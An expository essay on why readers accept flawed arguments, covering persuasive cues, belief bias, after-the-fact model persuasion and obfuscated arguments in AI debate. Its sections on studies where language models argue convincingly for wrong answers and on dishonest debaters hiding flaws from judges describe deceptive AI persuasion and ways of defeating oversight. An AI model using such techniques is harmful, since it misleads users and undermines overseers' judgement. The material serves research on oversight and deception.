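Weisberg and colleagues tested 81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 experts. All three groups rated good explanations above bad ones. Adding irrelevant neuroscience raised the novices' and students' ratings of bad explanations. It did not raise the experts' ratings of bad explanations, and it lowered their ratings of good ones.

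Väth and colleagues repeated the experiment online with 430 people, ranging from some without a high-school diploma to professors of neuroscience. Adding irrelevant neuroscience again raised ratings mainly among the less expert, and it lowered experts' ratings of bad explanations. But expertise did not noticeably help people tell good explanations from bad ones. On a scale from −3 to 3, the good explanations averaged 0.89 and the bad ones 0.20, and even some experienced academics gave high marks to circular explanations that only repeated the result.

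The effect of irrelevant neuroscience is also uneven. Väth and colleagues gave one of the 18 items to 887 biology and biochemistry students in lectures between 2008 and 2022. The neuroscience hardly changed ratings of the bad explanation but lowered those of the good one from 0.83 to 0.28, on a scale from −2 to 2. Bennett and McLaughlin pooled 60 experiments with 13,800 participants and found a mild effect among laypeople. It was stronger when people rated how satisfying an explanation was than when they rated how convincing it was or gave a verdict as jurors. The difference matters because people can find an explanation satisfying without accepting its conclusion.

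The evidence that brain images make an argument more persuasive is weaker than the evidence for neuroscience language. A 2008 study reported that a brain image makes the accompanying text more credible. *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image* (Michael, Newman and colleagues, 2013) reports ten replications with nearly 2,000 people, which did not reproduce the effect. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins describe another group's experiment, in which an image had no additional effect when the explanation already contained irrelevant neuroscience text.

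Technical vocabulary by itself may not make an argument much more persuasive. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins found that a phrase like "fMRI imaging" worked no better than "brain scans". Väth and colleagues cite work in which irrelevant information from a more basic science made explanations more appealing in psychology and several other fields. People may therefore be responding to the idea that someone has traced a phenomenon to something more fundamental. Jargon can even make a text less persuasive by making it harder to read, and Väth and colleagues cite evidence that clear language persuades better than pompous language. A short, plain mention of the brain may be more effective than a paragraph of specialist terms.

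Mathematics is persuasive for similar reasons. An equation commits its author to an exact claim that others can check if they know enough. Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, showed 200 Americans with postgraduate degrees the abstracts of two published papers, one about food sharing among foragers and the other about how a criminal record affects job applications. Eriksson added a sentence to one of the abstracts, chosen at random. The sentence announced a mathematical model of "sequential effects" and included an equation taken from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything else that the symbols could stand for.

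Participants rated the quality of each piece of research from 0 to 100. The table shows how many points higher, on average, they rated the abstract with the equation than the other.

| Field of degree | People | Advantage from the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science or technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities or social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
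| All | 200 | 4.7 |

The average advantage was small compared with the differences between individuals, which had a standard deviation of 21 points. The effect was no weaker in people who had read over 100 research reports than in people who had read 10 to 100. The experiment used only one equation, and Eriksson concedes that it did not test whether mathematical training itself made the difference. However, the pattern agrees with the neuroscience results, because in both cases the people who resisted the cue had training in the subject it came from.

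### Explanations written for wrong answers

Language models can combine these cues in a single explanation, as readily for a wrong answer as for a right one. *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test. The researchers took 500 multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, picked the second-best answer to each, and instructed language models to argue that it was definitely correct. People recruited online rated how convincing the answer was as 1, 3 or 5, both before and after reading the explanation.

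GPT-4's explanations raised the average rating from 2.96 to 3.53. Claude's raised it only from 3.66 to 3.72, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's only from 3.74 to 3.84. These results call for caution because the starting ratings differed by as much as 0.78 between the three models, more than any model's explanations changed the average, even though the answers appear to have been the same. Some of the answers were also not clearly wrong. One question asked what the government sometimes has too much of, and the model had to defend "trouble" when the intended answer was presumably "control".

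Ajwani and colleagues also used another language model to identify persuasive techniques in the explanations. Among explanations for the everyday-knowledge questions, it flagged selective evidence in 67% to 79%, confident overstatement in 38% to 65%, and appeals to authority in only 3% to 5%. In a second set of problems, about whether one sentence follows from another, it flagged over 90% of the explanations for reframing the question. The overstatement is unsurprising because the instructions had asked for a confident tone. Ajwani and colleagues expected models to use the same techniques when explaining correct answers, in which case readers would not be able to identify wrong answers by spotting these techniques.

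Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, ran a larger experiment with clearer right answers. Each of 589 people rated 20 statements from 1 ("Definitely False") to 5 ("Definitely True") and could revise each rating after seeing feedback from an AI system. Some participants saw only a label saying that the statement was true or false, while others also saw an explanation by GPT-3, an older language model. The feedback was sometimes wrong. The main results concern news headlines.

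1. An incorrect label alone raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points and lowered belief in true headlines by 1.72 points.
2. An explanation for the incorrect label raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72.
3. Among people who saw explanations, those for false headlines worked less well when they were logically invalid. Belief was 0.35 points lower than with logically valid ones.

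The label therefore caused most of the change, and the explanation added less than half as much as the label did. Danry and colleagues called an explanation valid if its truth would guarantee the label's truth, so a valid explanation for a wrong label had to contain a false statement. Participants seem to have noticed some of the reasons that did not support the conclusion, but they had more trouble with false reasons that would have supported it if true, which people usually need outside knowledge to catch.

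True headlines had no such protection. Invalid explanations of why a true headline was supposedly false seemed to lower belief in it slightly more than valid ones did, although the difference was not statistically reliable. A bad reason may more easily lead people to give up a belief than to adopt one.

Danry and colleagues also report, from an unplanned comparison, that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They suggest that deceptive explanations may be more novel or emotional, but people's initial ratings offer a simpler reason. If someone already suspects that a headline is false, an honest explanation can lower their rating only a little, while a deceptive one can raise it a lot. Length and reading difficulty do not account for the difference, because the two kinds of explanation were similar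 in both.

People who did well on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind were not reliably less affected by the deceptive feedback. People who called themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic were somewhat more likely to believe a false headline after a deceptive explanation. Danry and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, but participants rated their knowledge after seeing the feedback, so a persuasive explanation may have made them feel knowledgeable. This result does not contradict the neuroscience and mathematics experiments, which measured training rather than self-rated knowledge.

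In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged whether claims were true with help from model explanations, retrieved sources or both. They were less confident with explanations alone than with retrieved sources. But people were still too confident when they were wrong, with average confidence above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Those who took longer were hardly more accurate (correlation 0.10).

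### How selection changes what a cue is worth

Like a classifier's predictive but fragile features, a proxy cue improves quick judgements of ordinary inputs. How much it improves them depends on which arguments reach the reader. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows the dependence:

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{sound}\mid\text{cue})}{\Pr(\text{unsound}\mid\text{cue})}=\frac{\Pr(\text{sound})}{\Pr(\text{unsound})}\times\frac{\Pr(\text{cue}\mid\text{sound})}{\Pr(\text{cue}\mid\text{unsound})}$$

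The left side is the odds that an argument is sound after the reader has seen the cue. The first fraction on the right is the odds before the reader sees it, and the second measures how informative the cue is. All the probabilities are for the arguments this reader encounters, not all the arguments people write.

Suppose that 80% of sound arguments and 40% of unsound ones are detailed, and that a reader meets equal numbers of each. A detailed argument then has a 67% probability of being sound. Now suppose that everyone who argues for a false claim writes ten drafts, four of them detailed, and sends out only a detailed one. Every unsound argument the reader meets is now detailed, so the probability that a detailed argument is sound falls to 44%, even though the writers only chose among their drafts and didn't invent details or improve any draft.

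Selection can cause a milder form of the same error even when no one intends to mislead. Suppose a magazine receives 500 sound essays, 80% of them detailed, and 500 unsound essays, 40% of them detailed. If it prints only the detailed ones, it prints 400 sound essays and 200 unsound ones, so its readers see a larger share of sound essays than it received. But because every printed essay is detailed, detail no longer helps readers tell the sound ones from the unsound ones. A reader who knows that two-thirds of the printed essays are sound, and then doubles the odds because an essay is detailed, counts the same cue twice and puts the probability that the essay is sound at 80% instead of 67%.

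The experiments on cues involved almost no selection for persuasiveness. Eriksson used a single equation. Danry and colleagues generated five honest and five deceptive explanations for each headline, ranked them automatically by how closely they matched the headline and how little they repeated themselves, and then checked their facts and logic. They did not select explanations by how readers reacted. The small effects therefore show what happens when someone just adds a cue, and they may understate what someone could achieve by trying many combinations and keeping the most persuasive.

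Readers can learn to distrust a cue such as ease of reading. Ye and colleagues describe earlier research in which participants came to associate ease of reading with falsehood, which reversed the illusory truth effect. But readers can learn this only if they find out which claims were false. Someone who accepts a polished argument for a false claim and never discovers the mistake will remember the argument as both polished and correct.

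## Mistakes people make in checking an argument's reasoning

Readers who ignore fluency, length and jargon and check an argument step by step can still accept a bad one. Psychologists have studied this with very short arguments, where there is no doubt about whether the conclusion follows. Even then, people's opinion of the conclusion affects how they judge the reasoning.

### Belief bias

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument valid because its conclusion is believable. *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983) measured this bias with syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion.

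Suppose that no addictive things are cheap and that some cigarettes are cheap. It follows that some cigarettes are not addictive, because the cheap ones can't be, but this conclusion sounds false. Some addictive things are obviously not cigarettes, but that doesn't follow from the premises, which could both be true even if the only addictive things were expensive cigarettes.

In the first experiment, 24 students each read four passages of about 80 words. Each passage was written like a current affairs article and contained a syllogism. Evans and colleagues told the students to assume everything in the passage was true and to say whether a given conclusion necessarily followed. Two more experiments used 64 and 32 students. The table shows how often students accepted each kind of conclusion.

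| Conclusion | First experiment | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid and believable | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Valid but unbelievable | 46% | 62% | 53% |
| Invalid but believable | 92% | 66% | 67% |
| Invalid and unbelievable | 8% | 13% | 6% |

Students accepted at least two-thirds of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions and rejected 38% to 54% of the valid ones with unbelievable conclusions. A group in the second experiment who saw only the bare premises showed the same bias, so the passages did not cause it. In the third experiment, Evans and colleagues stressed twice that students should answer "yes" only if the conclusion followed from the passage. The bias remained large, so misunderstanding the task did not seem to explain it.

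Evans and colleagues also recorded students explaining their answers. In the second experiment, 29 of the recorded students accepted the valid but unbelievable conclusion, and 24 of them mentioned both premises. Only one of the 19 who rejected it mentioned both premises. The students who answered correctly seem to have worked from the premises, although some may have mentioned them only to justify an answer they had already chosen.

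The believable conclusions in these experiments were true, so a student who accepted a bad argument for one did not acquire a false belief. Belief bias does harm when a false claim sounds plausible, because readers then accept an argument they would have rejected for a less plausible claim. It could also help a writer lead readers to an implausible conclusion, if each intermediate conclusion sounds reasonable and readers don't check whether it follows from the one before.

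### Lower standards or worse reasoning

In all three experiments, an argument's validity affected students' answers much more when its conclusion was unbelievable. Newstead, Pollard and colleagues describe two explanations in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*. One is selective scrutiny, in which people look at the conclusion first and check the logic only if they find it unbelievable. The other is that people misunderstand logical necessity and treat a conclusion that is merely consistent with the premises as if it followed from them.

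Later researchers questioned whether people really reason worse about believable conclusions or just accept them more readily. They used signal detection theory, which separates how well someone can tell two things apart from how willing they are to say "yes". Suppose every argument gives a reader some impression of strength, and the reader accepts it if the impression passes a threshold. Valid arguments seem stronger on average, say by one standard deviation. With a high threshold, the reader might accept 50% of valid arguments and 16% of invalid ones. If the reader lowers the threshold by two standard deviations for believable conclusions, these figures rise to 98% and 84%. The gap shrinks from 34 percentage points to 14, even though the reader can tell valid from invalid arguments as well as before.

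People are more likely to accept an argument as valid when they find its conclusion believable, a tendency called belief bias. In *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018) pooled 22 experiments in which 993 people rated their confidence in each judgement. They estimated that people distinguished valid from invalid arguments about equally well whether the conclusions were believable (0.62 standard deviations apart) or unbelievable (0.67). They attribute the bias to a lower threshold for accepting arguments with believable conclusions, as do Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2019) in *Belief bias is response bias*.

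The original results don't fit this explanation as well. The same calculation on the averages from Evans and colleagues' second experiment gives a separation of about 0.7 for believable conclusions and 1.4 for unbelievable ones. Averages over a few dozen people can mislead, but the larger collection also contains people who showed this pattern. Trippas and colleagues reanalyzed data from 182 participants who had taken a three-question test of resisting tempting wrong answers. Among the 111 who got at least one question right, the separation was 0.91 for believable conclusions and 1.38 for unbelievable ones. Among the 71 who got none right, it was 0.55 for believable conclusions and 0.49 for unbelievable ones, so combining the two groups hides much of the difference in the first.

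Trippas, Handley and Verde, in *The SDT model of belief bias*, had already found that believability affected accuracy for complex syllogisms but not for simple ones. According to *The neural correlates of belief bias*, they concluded that believability affected accuracy among people of higher cognitive ability and when people had unlimited time. This makes sense if checking the logic takes skill and time, and people who have both use them mainly on conclusions they doubt. Nearly everyone seems to lower their standards for a believable conclusion, and more analytical people also seem to check it less well than an unbelievable one. They still judged believable conclusions better than the less analytical group judged either kind.

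### Stricter standards for other people's arguments

If people scrutinize arguments less when they agree with the conclusion, they should be lenient towards their own arguments. *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2015) tested this by having people evaluate their own arguments without knowing the arguments were theirs.

1. They gave 237 people in the United States five short logic problems. Participants chose one of five answers to each and explained their choice.
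2. Participants then saw each problem again, with a reminder of their answer and a different answer and explanation attributed to another participant. They could change their mind.
3. On the fourth problem, Trouche and colleagues switched the two. The "reminder" showed an answer the participant had not given, and the other person's answer and explanation were really the participant's own.
4. Afterwards they described the trick and asked whether participants had noticed it. They analysed the responses of those who said no.

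Of the participants, 53% said they had noticed. Of the rest, 56% rejected their own argument. The rejection rate was 66% for arguments supporting wrong answers and 41% for those supporting right answers, so these participants were more discerning as well as more critical.

A second experiment, with 174 people, asked for quick, intuitive answers. Participants then had to justify these answers and could change them. On the problem that Trouche and colleagues would later manipulate, only 23 of 164 participants changed their answer, and participants were about as likely to abandon a right answer as a wrong one. When their own arguments were then presented as someone else's, people who didn't notice rejected 58% of them (69% of those for wrong answers and 43% of those for right ones). Writing a justification had hardly helped participants find their mistakes, but reading it as a stranger's did.

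Leaving out everyone who noticed the trick may have distorted these figures. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, a magazine article about the experiments, points out that those people tended to have done well on the problems, so the others may not have been paying much attention. Inattention could explain why people failed to recognise their own words, but it does not easily explain why they rejected bad arguments more often than good ones. A more serious limitation is that participants who rejected the argument kept an answer they believed was their own, so some may have rejected it out of loyalty to that answer. Whenever the argument was for a wrong answer, the answer they kept was also the right one, and they may have recognised it without finding the flaw in the argument.

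Disagreeing with an argument's conclusion may make people check it more than distrusting its author does. Mercier and Sperber (2019) predict that a speaker's status affects how much effort listeners make, but not what they conclude for a given amount of effort. In an experiment they describe, attributing equally strong arguments to highly trusted or highly distrusted sources did not seem to change how people evaluated them. If disagreement does matter more, a reader who is wary of advertisers can still be easily misled by an advertisement that supports what the reader already thinks. Even the participants who believed they were judging a stranger's arguments accepted about a third of the arguments they had themselves given for wrong answers.

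### Flaws that readers pass over

Some flaws are hard to see because they lie outside the part of a sentence that readers are checking. For example, when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two", although they know that the Ark was Noah's. The psychologists Erickson and Mattson described this error in 1981, and it became known as the Moses illusion. Because the question is about a number and presupposes the name, readers seem to check the name only roughly. They would notice a name like Nixon, but Moses is close enough to Noah to pass because both are major figures from the early books of the Bible.

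A writer can also get a false premise past readers by mentioning it while introducing a question they will find more interesting. This closely fits the definition of a blind spot, because readers already know the fact that would expose the error and only need a reason to think of it.

An argument can also fail because a word changes meaning between steps, which logicians call equivocation. One example is the argument that a theory is a guess nobody has confirmed, that evolution is a theory, and that evolution is therefore a guess nobody has confirmed. The first premise is true only in the everyday sense of "theory", and the second only in the scientific sense, a well-tested body of explanation. A reader who checks the premises one at a time will naturally read each in the sense that makes it true, and accept both. To find the error, the reader has to apply one meaning everywhere the word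 appears.

Readers can also mistake familiarity with a subject for knowledge of how it works. In 2002, Rozenblit and Keil reported that people overestimate how well they understand everyday devices such as zips, an error known as the illusion of explanatory depth. People rated their understanding lower after they tried to write out, step by step, how a device works. Most people know that moving the slider closes a zip, but they don't notice that they can't explain how it makes the teeth lock together until they try. Readers may likewise approve a step in an economic argument, such as the claim that higher interest rates reduce inflation, because they wrongly feel they understand it. Trying to write out how higher rates reduce inflation would reveal the gap, but people rarely do this while reading.

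### Explanations fitted after the fact

An argument can mislead by how it explains the facts, even if they are all true and the reader already knows them. The economists Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021) call this "model persuasion" in *Using Models to Persuade*. A model here is an account of how the known data came about, which the reader uses to predict what will happen next.

They assume that a listener adopts whichever of the proposed models best fits the known data. Write *h* for the data, *ω* for the unknown quantity that the listener cares about, and *μ*₀ for the listener's beliefs about *ω* beforehand. The fit of a model *m* is the probability it gives to the data, averaged over those beliefs:

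$$\Pr(h \mid m, \mu_0)=\int \pi_m(h \mid \omega)\, d\mu_0(\omega)$$

Here π*ₘ*(*h* | *ω*) is the probability of the data *h* under model *m* if the unknown quantity is *ω*. The listener prefers *m* to another model if this probability is at least as high as the other model's. The rule doesn't depend on how plausible *m* was before anyone saw the data.

Suppose someone tosses a coin ten times and gets five heads followed by five tails. If the coin is fair, the probability of this sequence is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/1024. A bystander claims that the coin was made to land heads 90% of the time for the first five tosses and tails 90% of the time for the last five. If so, the probability is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The sequence is about 357 times as likely under the bystander's story as with a fair coin, so a listener who follows the rule believes the story.

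But a fair coin produces this sequence as often as any other. Whatever the ten tosses had been, the bystander could have claimed that the coin was certain to land as it did on the first toss and was fair afterwards, and that story would have fitted twice as well as the truth. Usually a much better fit is available. Bayes' rule corrects for this by accounting for how likely each story was beforehand. If one coin in a million behaves as the bystander describes, the odds are still about 2,800 to 1 against the bystander's story after the ten tosses.

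Schwartzstein and Sunderam illustrate the rule with a more realistic case. An entrepreneur's first two companies failed and the next three succeeded, and an investor is estimating the sixth's chance of success. If every company had the same chance of success, and the investor at first considers every value of that chance equally likely, then the probability of this record is 1.7% and the investor should give the sixth company a 57% chance. The entrepreneur suggests that something changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies matter for predicting the sixth. Under this story, the probability of the record rises to 8.3% and the predicted chance of success to 80%. The investor accepts the story because it fits the record better, even though in this example it is false.

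The entrepreneur's story fits the record five times better than the truth does, partly because the entrepreneur chose the moment of change after seeing the results. The change could have happened at any of the four points between companies. If the investor considers all four equally likely and averages over them, the probability of the record is about 3.8%, only 2.3 times its probability under the truth. The investor would still have to consider how often an entrepreneur's chances change at all.

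A persuader can't make people believe just anything this way. A model that fits the data very well makes the data unsurprising, and unsurprising data should not change anyone's mind much. In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's example, nobody can present one successful free throw as a sign of a once-in-a-generation basketball talent, because ordinary players make free throws all the time. More data does not necessarily protect the listener, though, because a longer record contains more places where somebody can claim that things changed.

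Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory assumes that listeners don't come up with their own models, don't discount a story because its author is biased, and don't allow for the fact that the author could choose it after seeing the data. They report that their main conclusions still hold when listeners are somewhat more sceptical. Barron and Fries (2024), in *Narrative Persuasion*, ran an experiment to test whether people behave this way.

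In one experiment, pairs of participants saw ten years of successes and failures at an imaginary company. Both knew that the company had changed its chief executive once and that its chance of success might have changed at that point. One participant, the "advisor", sent the other, the "investor", a story that gave the year of the change and the chance of success before and after it. The investor then estimated the company's current chance of success. Some advisors earned more if the investor was accurate, while others earned more if the investor was too optimistic or too pessimistic.

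Biased advisors moved investors away from the truth, even when investors knew the advisors had no private information. Advisors also adjusted the parts of the story that did not affect their pay. For example, an advisor who wanted to make the current chief executive look good could claim that he or she took over in an earlier year, which credited him or her with more of the successful years, and then lower the previous chief executive's stated chance of success to match. When Barron and Fries made a story fit the data less well, investors were less likely to believe it, as the theory predicts.

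In one test, investors who had to choose between an advisor's story and the process that generated the data chose the story 49% of the time. With only ten years of results, the true process often doesn't fit the data best, so even a sensible investor would sometimes choose wrongly. But the investors had every fact they needed to be suspicious of a close fit, and none of the three protections Barron and Fries tried brought the average investor closer to the truth. Competition helped somewhat, because advisors made less biased claims when competing with a story that fitted the data well.

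A good fit between an explanation and the facts is therefore another proxy cue. True explanations tend to fit the facts, and someone who predicts the facts in advance deserves credit. But a persuader who already has the facts can try different explanations until one fits.

### Fallacies as reasonable probabilistic arguments

People may be better at judging arguments than tests of strict logic suggest. The psychologists Hahn and Oaksford argued in 2007 that many textbook fallacies are reasonable if we treat them as probabilistic arguments, which make a conclusion more likely without proving it. Trouche and colleagues cite this work as evidence that people mostly accept strong arguments when they evaluate someone else's.

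One such fallacy is the argument from ignorance, which takes a lack of evidence against a claim as evidence for it. "Nobody has found that this drug is harmful, so it is safe" has this form, and its strength depends on how hard people have looked. Suppose a drug has a 50% chance of being harmful, and each independent test detects harm 30% of the time if the drug is harmful and never if it is safe. The probability that the drug is safe is 59% after one clean test and 97% after ten. The argument has the same form in both cases, so a rule that rejects every argument from ignorance would discard good evidence.

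This reply also excuses part of belief bias. What a reader already knows about a conclusion is relevant to whether it is true, and one bad syllogism is no reason to doubt that some addictive things are not cigarettes. But the reply does not excuse a reader who wrongly says that the conclusion follows from the premises, or who becomes more certain of it because of an argument that doesn't support it.

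Thinking in probabilities does not help readers who miss a false premise that their own knowledge contradicts, or who combine two premises that are both true only if a word means something different in each. Readers who overestimate how well they understand a mechanism will assign too high a probability to any step that depends on it, and the error will carry through to the conclusion. Believing a story only because it fits the evidence is itself a mistake in probabilistic reasoning, since Bayes' rule requires readers to consider how likely the story was before they saw the evidence.

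The calculation also depends on how the evidence reached the reader. If the drug's manufacturer ran 30 tests and published ten clean ones, those ten are almost no evidence that the drug is safe. Even a harmful drug would pass about 21 of the 30, so the manufacturer could almost certainly have found ten clean tests to publish either way. A reader who knows about the other 20 tests should leave the probability that the drug is safe near 50%. Without that information, the same reader would put it at 97% without making any error in reasoning.

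## Long arguments whose flaw nobody can locate

An argument can mislead even a reader who correctly judges every step they check. Suppose an argument has twenty independent steps, each with a 95% chance of being right. The chance that all twenty are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the argument probably contains a mistake. But a reader who carefully checks one step has a 95% chance of finding nothing wrong. If the argument instead has 100 steps, each with a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is about 37%, and a reader who checks one step has a 99% chance of finding nothing wrong.

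How much a mistake matters depends on how the steps fit together. If each step relies on the one before, a single mistake leaves the conclusion unsupported, though it may still be true.

### Debates in which neither side could find the mistake

Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, ran into this problem while testing debate, a procedure in which two opponents argue for different answers before a judge who knows less than they do. They hoped the judge would not need to follow a whole argument. If one debater makes a false claim, the other can challenge it, and the first has to defend it with smaller claims. The debaters continue until they disagree about something the judge can check.

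Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics problems in front of human judges. They recruited the judges online and accepted only those who got all five questions right on a critical-reasoning test and at least one easy physics problem wrong, so the judges could follow an argument but probably couldn't work out the answer themselves. They also changed the rules several times to stop debaters from dodging questions or shifting the meaning of their claims. Even then, a debater defending a wrong answer could often produce an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate.

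An obfuscated argument is a long argument that reaches a false conclusion through a flawed step that neither its author nor its critic can locate. The critic may know that the conclusion is false, perhaps because they solved the problem another way. But when the judge asks which step is wrong, the critic can only answer that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Quick tests can show that such a number isn't prime, but they don't reveal its factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. One debater correctly argues that the number has smaller factors, citing a test and a proof that the test works. The other argues that it has none, claiming that there are none below a certain size and none above it. At least one of the second debater's two claims is false, but the honest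 debater can't say which without learning where a factor lies.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the dishonest debater divides the possible factors into many ranges and claims that each range contains none. With 1,000 ranges, at least 998 of these claims are true, because the number has only two factors apart from 1 and itself. The honest debater has to guess which range to dispute, and will almost certainly pick one that contains no factor.

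An honest argument can look much the same to the judge. It may also be long, and the dishonest debater can claim that it contains a mistake without saying where. Suppose the judge thinks a 1,000-step argument is equally likely to be entirely correct or to contain one fatal error. After checking 20 steps and finding no error, the judge should be only 50.5% confident that the argument is sound. To reach 95%, the judge would have to check about 950 steps.

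Barnes and Christiano doubt that the factor example would be a problem in a real debate. The honest debater could explain that checking a proof is much easier than finding a factor, so someone would probably have found a mistake in the proof. They saw no such obvious difference in the physics debates. In two honest arguments they published, the debaters had written out less than half of the argument and already had around 30 claims. On the smallest claims, the two sides' probabilities differed by at most about 4 percentage points. A judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater, which is probably too much to expect.

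An obfuscated argument usually doesn't reflect how its author came to a belief, but this doesn't distinguish it from an honest one. Honest experts often rely on shortcuts and intuitions learned from experience, and have to construct a different, longer argument for a layperson. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90% confident in many answers without being able to justify that confidence, in a reasonable time, through steps a layperson can verify.

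Barnes and Christiano published examples but no success rate, and they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Their debates show that people can produce such arguments about physics, but not how often the arguments would work in other subjects.

### When to trust a long argument

A judge can trust a long argument if someone can search all of it for flaws. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) describes a form of debate in which one side writes out its whole argument in steps that people can judge. The other side points to a step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. This takes little of the judge's time, but someone still has to write the whole argument. If a language model reaches an answer through shortcuts learned in training, an argument for it that people can follow may be far too long to write out. The debaters could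 save effort by expanding only the parts they dispute, but the critic may not know which part to dispute.

A judge can also trust an argument whose conclusion would still hold despite several errors. Suppose a conclusion rests on 1,000 pieces of evidence and is wrong only if at least 100 of them are flawed. If it is wrong, checking 30 random pieces will reveal a flaw at least 95% of the time.

Otherwise, the argument's defender has to show that someone would have found a flaw if there were one. This is hard when the defender's confidence comes from intuition built up over many similar problems. Barnes and Christiano note that even in mathematics, people have believed some incorrect proofs for years.

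*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests letting the critic test the defender on related problems whose answers the critic already knows. In the factor example, the critic could multiply two large primes and ask the defender which range contains the smaller one. If the defender can't answer, there is little reason to trust its claims about which ranges are empty in the original problem. The idea works only in some cases.

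### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose rules under which the critic doesn't have to find the flaw. One side, the prover, gives an answer and argues for it, while the other, the estimator, only states probabilities.

1. The prover says whether the main claim is true or false, and the estimator gives the probability that it is true.
2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into smaller claims that would together settle it.
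3. The estimator gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The prover gains points if the new probabilities conflict with the old one in the direction the prover predicted, and loses points if they conflict in the other direction.
5. The prover picks one of the smaller claims, and the two sides repeat steps 2 to 4 for it.
6. In the last round, human judgement replaces the estimator's new probabilities.

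In each round, the prover's score is

$$r_k=\frac{s\,(m-p)}{\rho^{k}}$$

and the estimator's is the negative of this. Here *p* is the estimator's probability for the claim under discussion. A random draw from the estimator's new probabilities gives an answer to each smaller claim, and *m* is 1 if those answers make the larger claim true and 0 if they make it false. The prover sets *s* to 1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The round number *k* counts down to 0, so later rounds count for more, and *ρ* measures how fragile the argument is. The prover also earns 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) at the start if its answer matches one drawn from the estimator's first probability, where *d* is the number of rounds before the last.

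Suppose the prover offers ten smaller claims, and both sides know that exactly one is false but not which. The estimator can express this by giving each claim a 90% chance of being true and the main claim a 0% chance. These probabilities are consistent, so the prover gains nothing by comparing them. The prover will probably continue with a true claim, for which the estimator's probability is off by only 10 percentage points. The estimator can therefore do well while admitting that it doesn't know where the flaw is, whereas a critic in the same position would usually lose in the earlier form of debate.

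Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under these rules, an honest prover earns an average of at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) whatever the estimator does, provided it knows the answers to all the smaller claims and its argument is not too fragile. They also prove that, against any prover, some estimator can limit the average score to about that amount times the share of questions the prover answers correctly. Training a prover to maximise its score against such estimators therefore rewards correct answers.

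If each claim splits into a few smaller ones, the estimator needs only moderately more computation than the prover. Its computation includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of smaller claims. That factor is 64 for two claims but about a billion for the ten in the example.

The honest prover's guarantee assumes that the argument is stable. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each smaller claim has probability at most *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion has probability at most *ρε* of being wrong. For a chain of twenty steps, *ρ* is 20. If each step has a 5% chance of being wrong and no two errors occur together, the chain is certain to contain an error.

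Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider the claim that most studies find a drug effective, in a case where two-thirds do. Critics would have to discredit a sixth of all the studies to remove the majority, and *ρ* is only 4. So if each favourable study has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of losing the majority is at most 20%.

The estimator can still defeat a dishonest prover whose argument is unstable, so the rules protect against obfuscated arguments in either case. But an honest prover who has only an unstable argument also loses. Barnes and Christiano wanted a way to tell honest fragile arguments from obfuscated ones, and these rules reject both. This is sensible if accepting a false claim is worse than rejecting a true one, but it excludes many mathematical proofs, whose conclusions may depend on every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write such proofs in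 a form that software can check.

The result concerns average scores, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular question. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists but gives no practical way to build one, because its construction needs the correct answers. An earlier version of the main theorem defined stability incorrectly. Three researchers who later joined the paper found and corrected the error.

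Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train provers and estimators in practice. Small language models, with one to eight billion parameters, debated answers to reading-comprehension questions about long passages, and larger models judged the final claims. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its prover hardly changed during training. The larger versions did not learn reliably either. In a sample debate, the smaller claims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it could read the passage.

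Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what models learn from training, and say the models' small size doesn't fully explain it. Their experiment can't establish this, because the models struggled even to break a claim into sensible parts. The debates were also short and contained no deliberately hidden flaws. Guan and Hou don't think their results refute the theory, but the results do show that rewarding the right behaviour is not enough to make a model learn it.

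### Whether failing to find a flaw obliges a reader to agree

A reader can doubt an argument without finding its flaw, but may seem dogmatic for doing so. John Stuart Mill wrote that someone who can't refute the reasons on the other side has no ground for preferring either opinion. In *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, Fantl (2018) argues that a reader can find every step of an argument compelling, fail to find a flaw, and still know that its conclusion is false.

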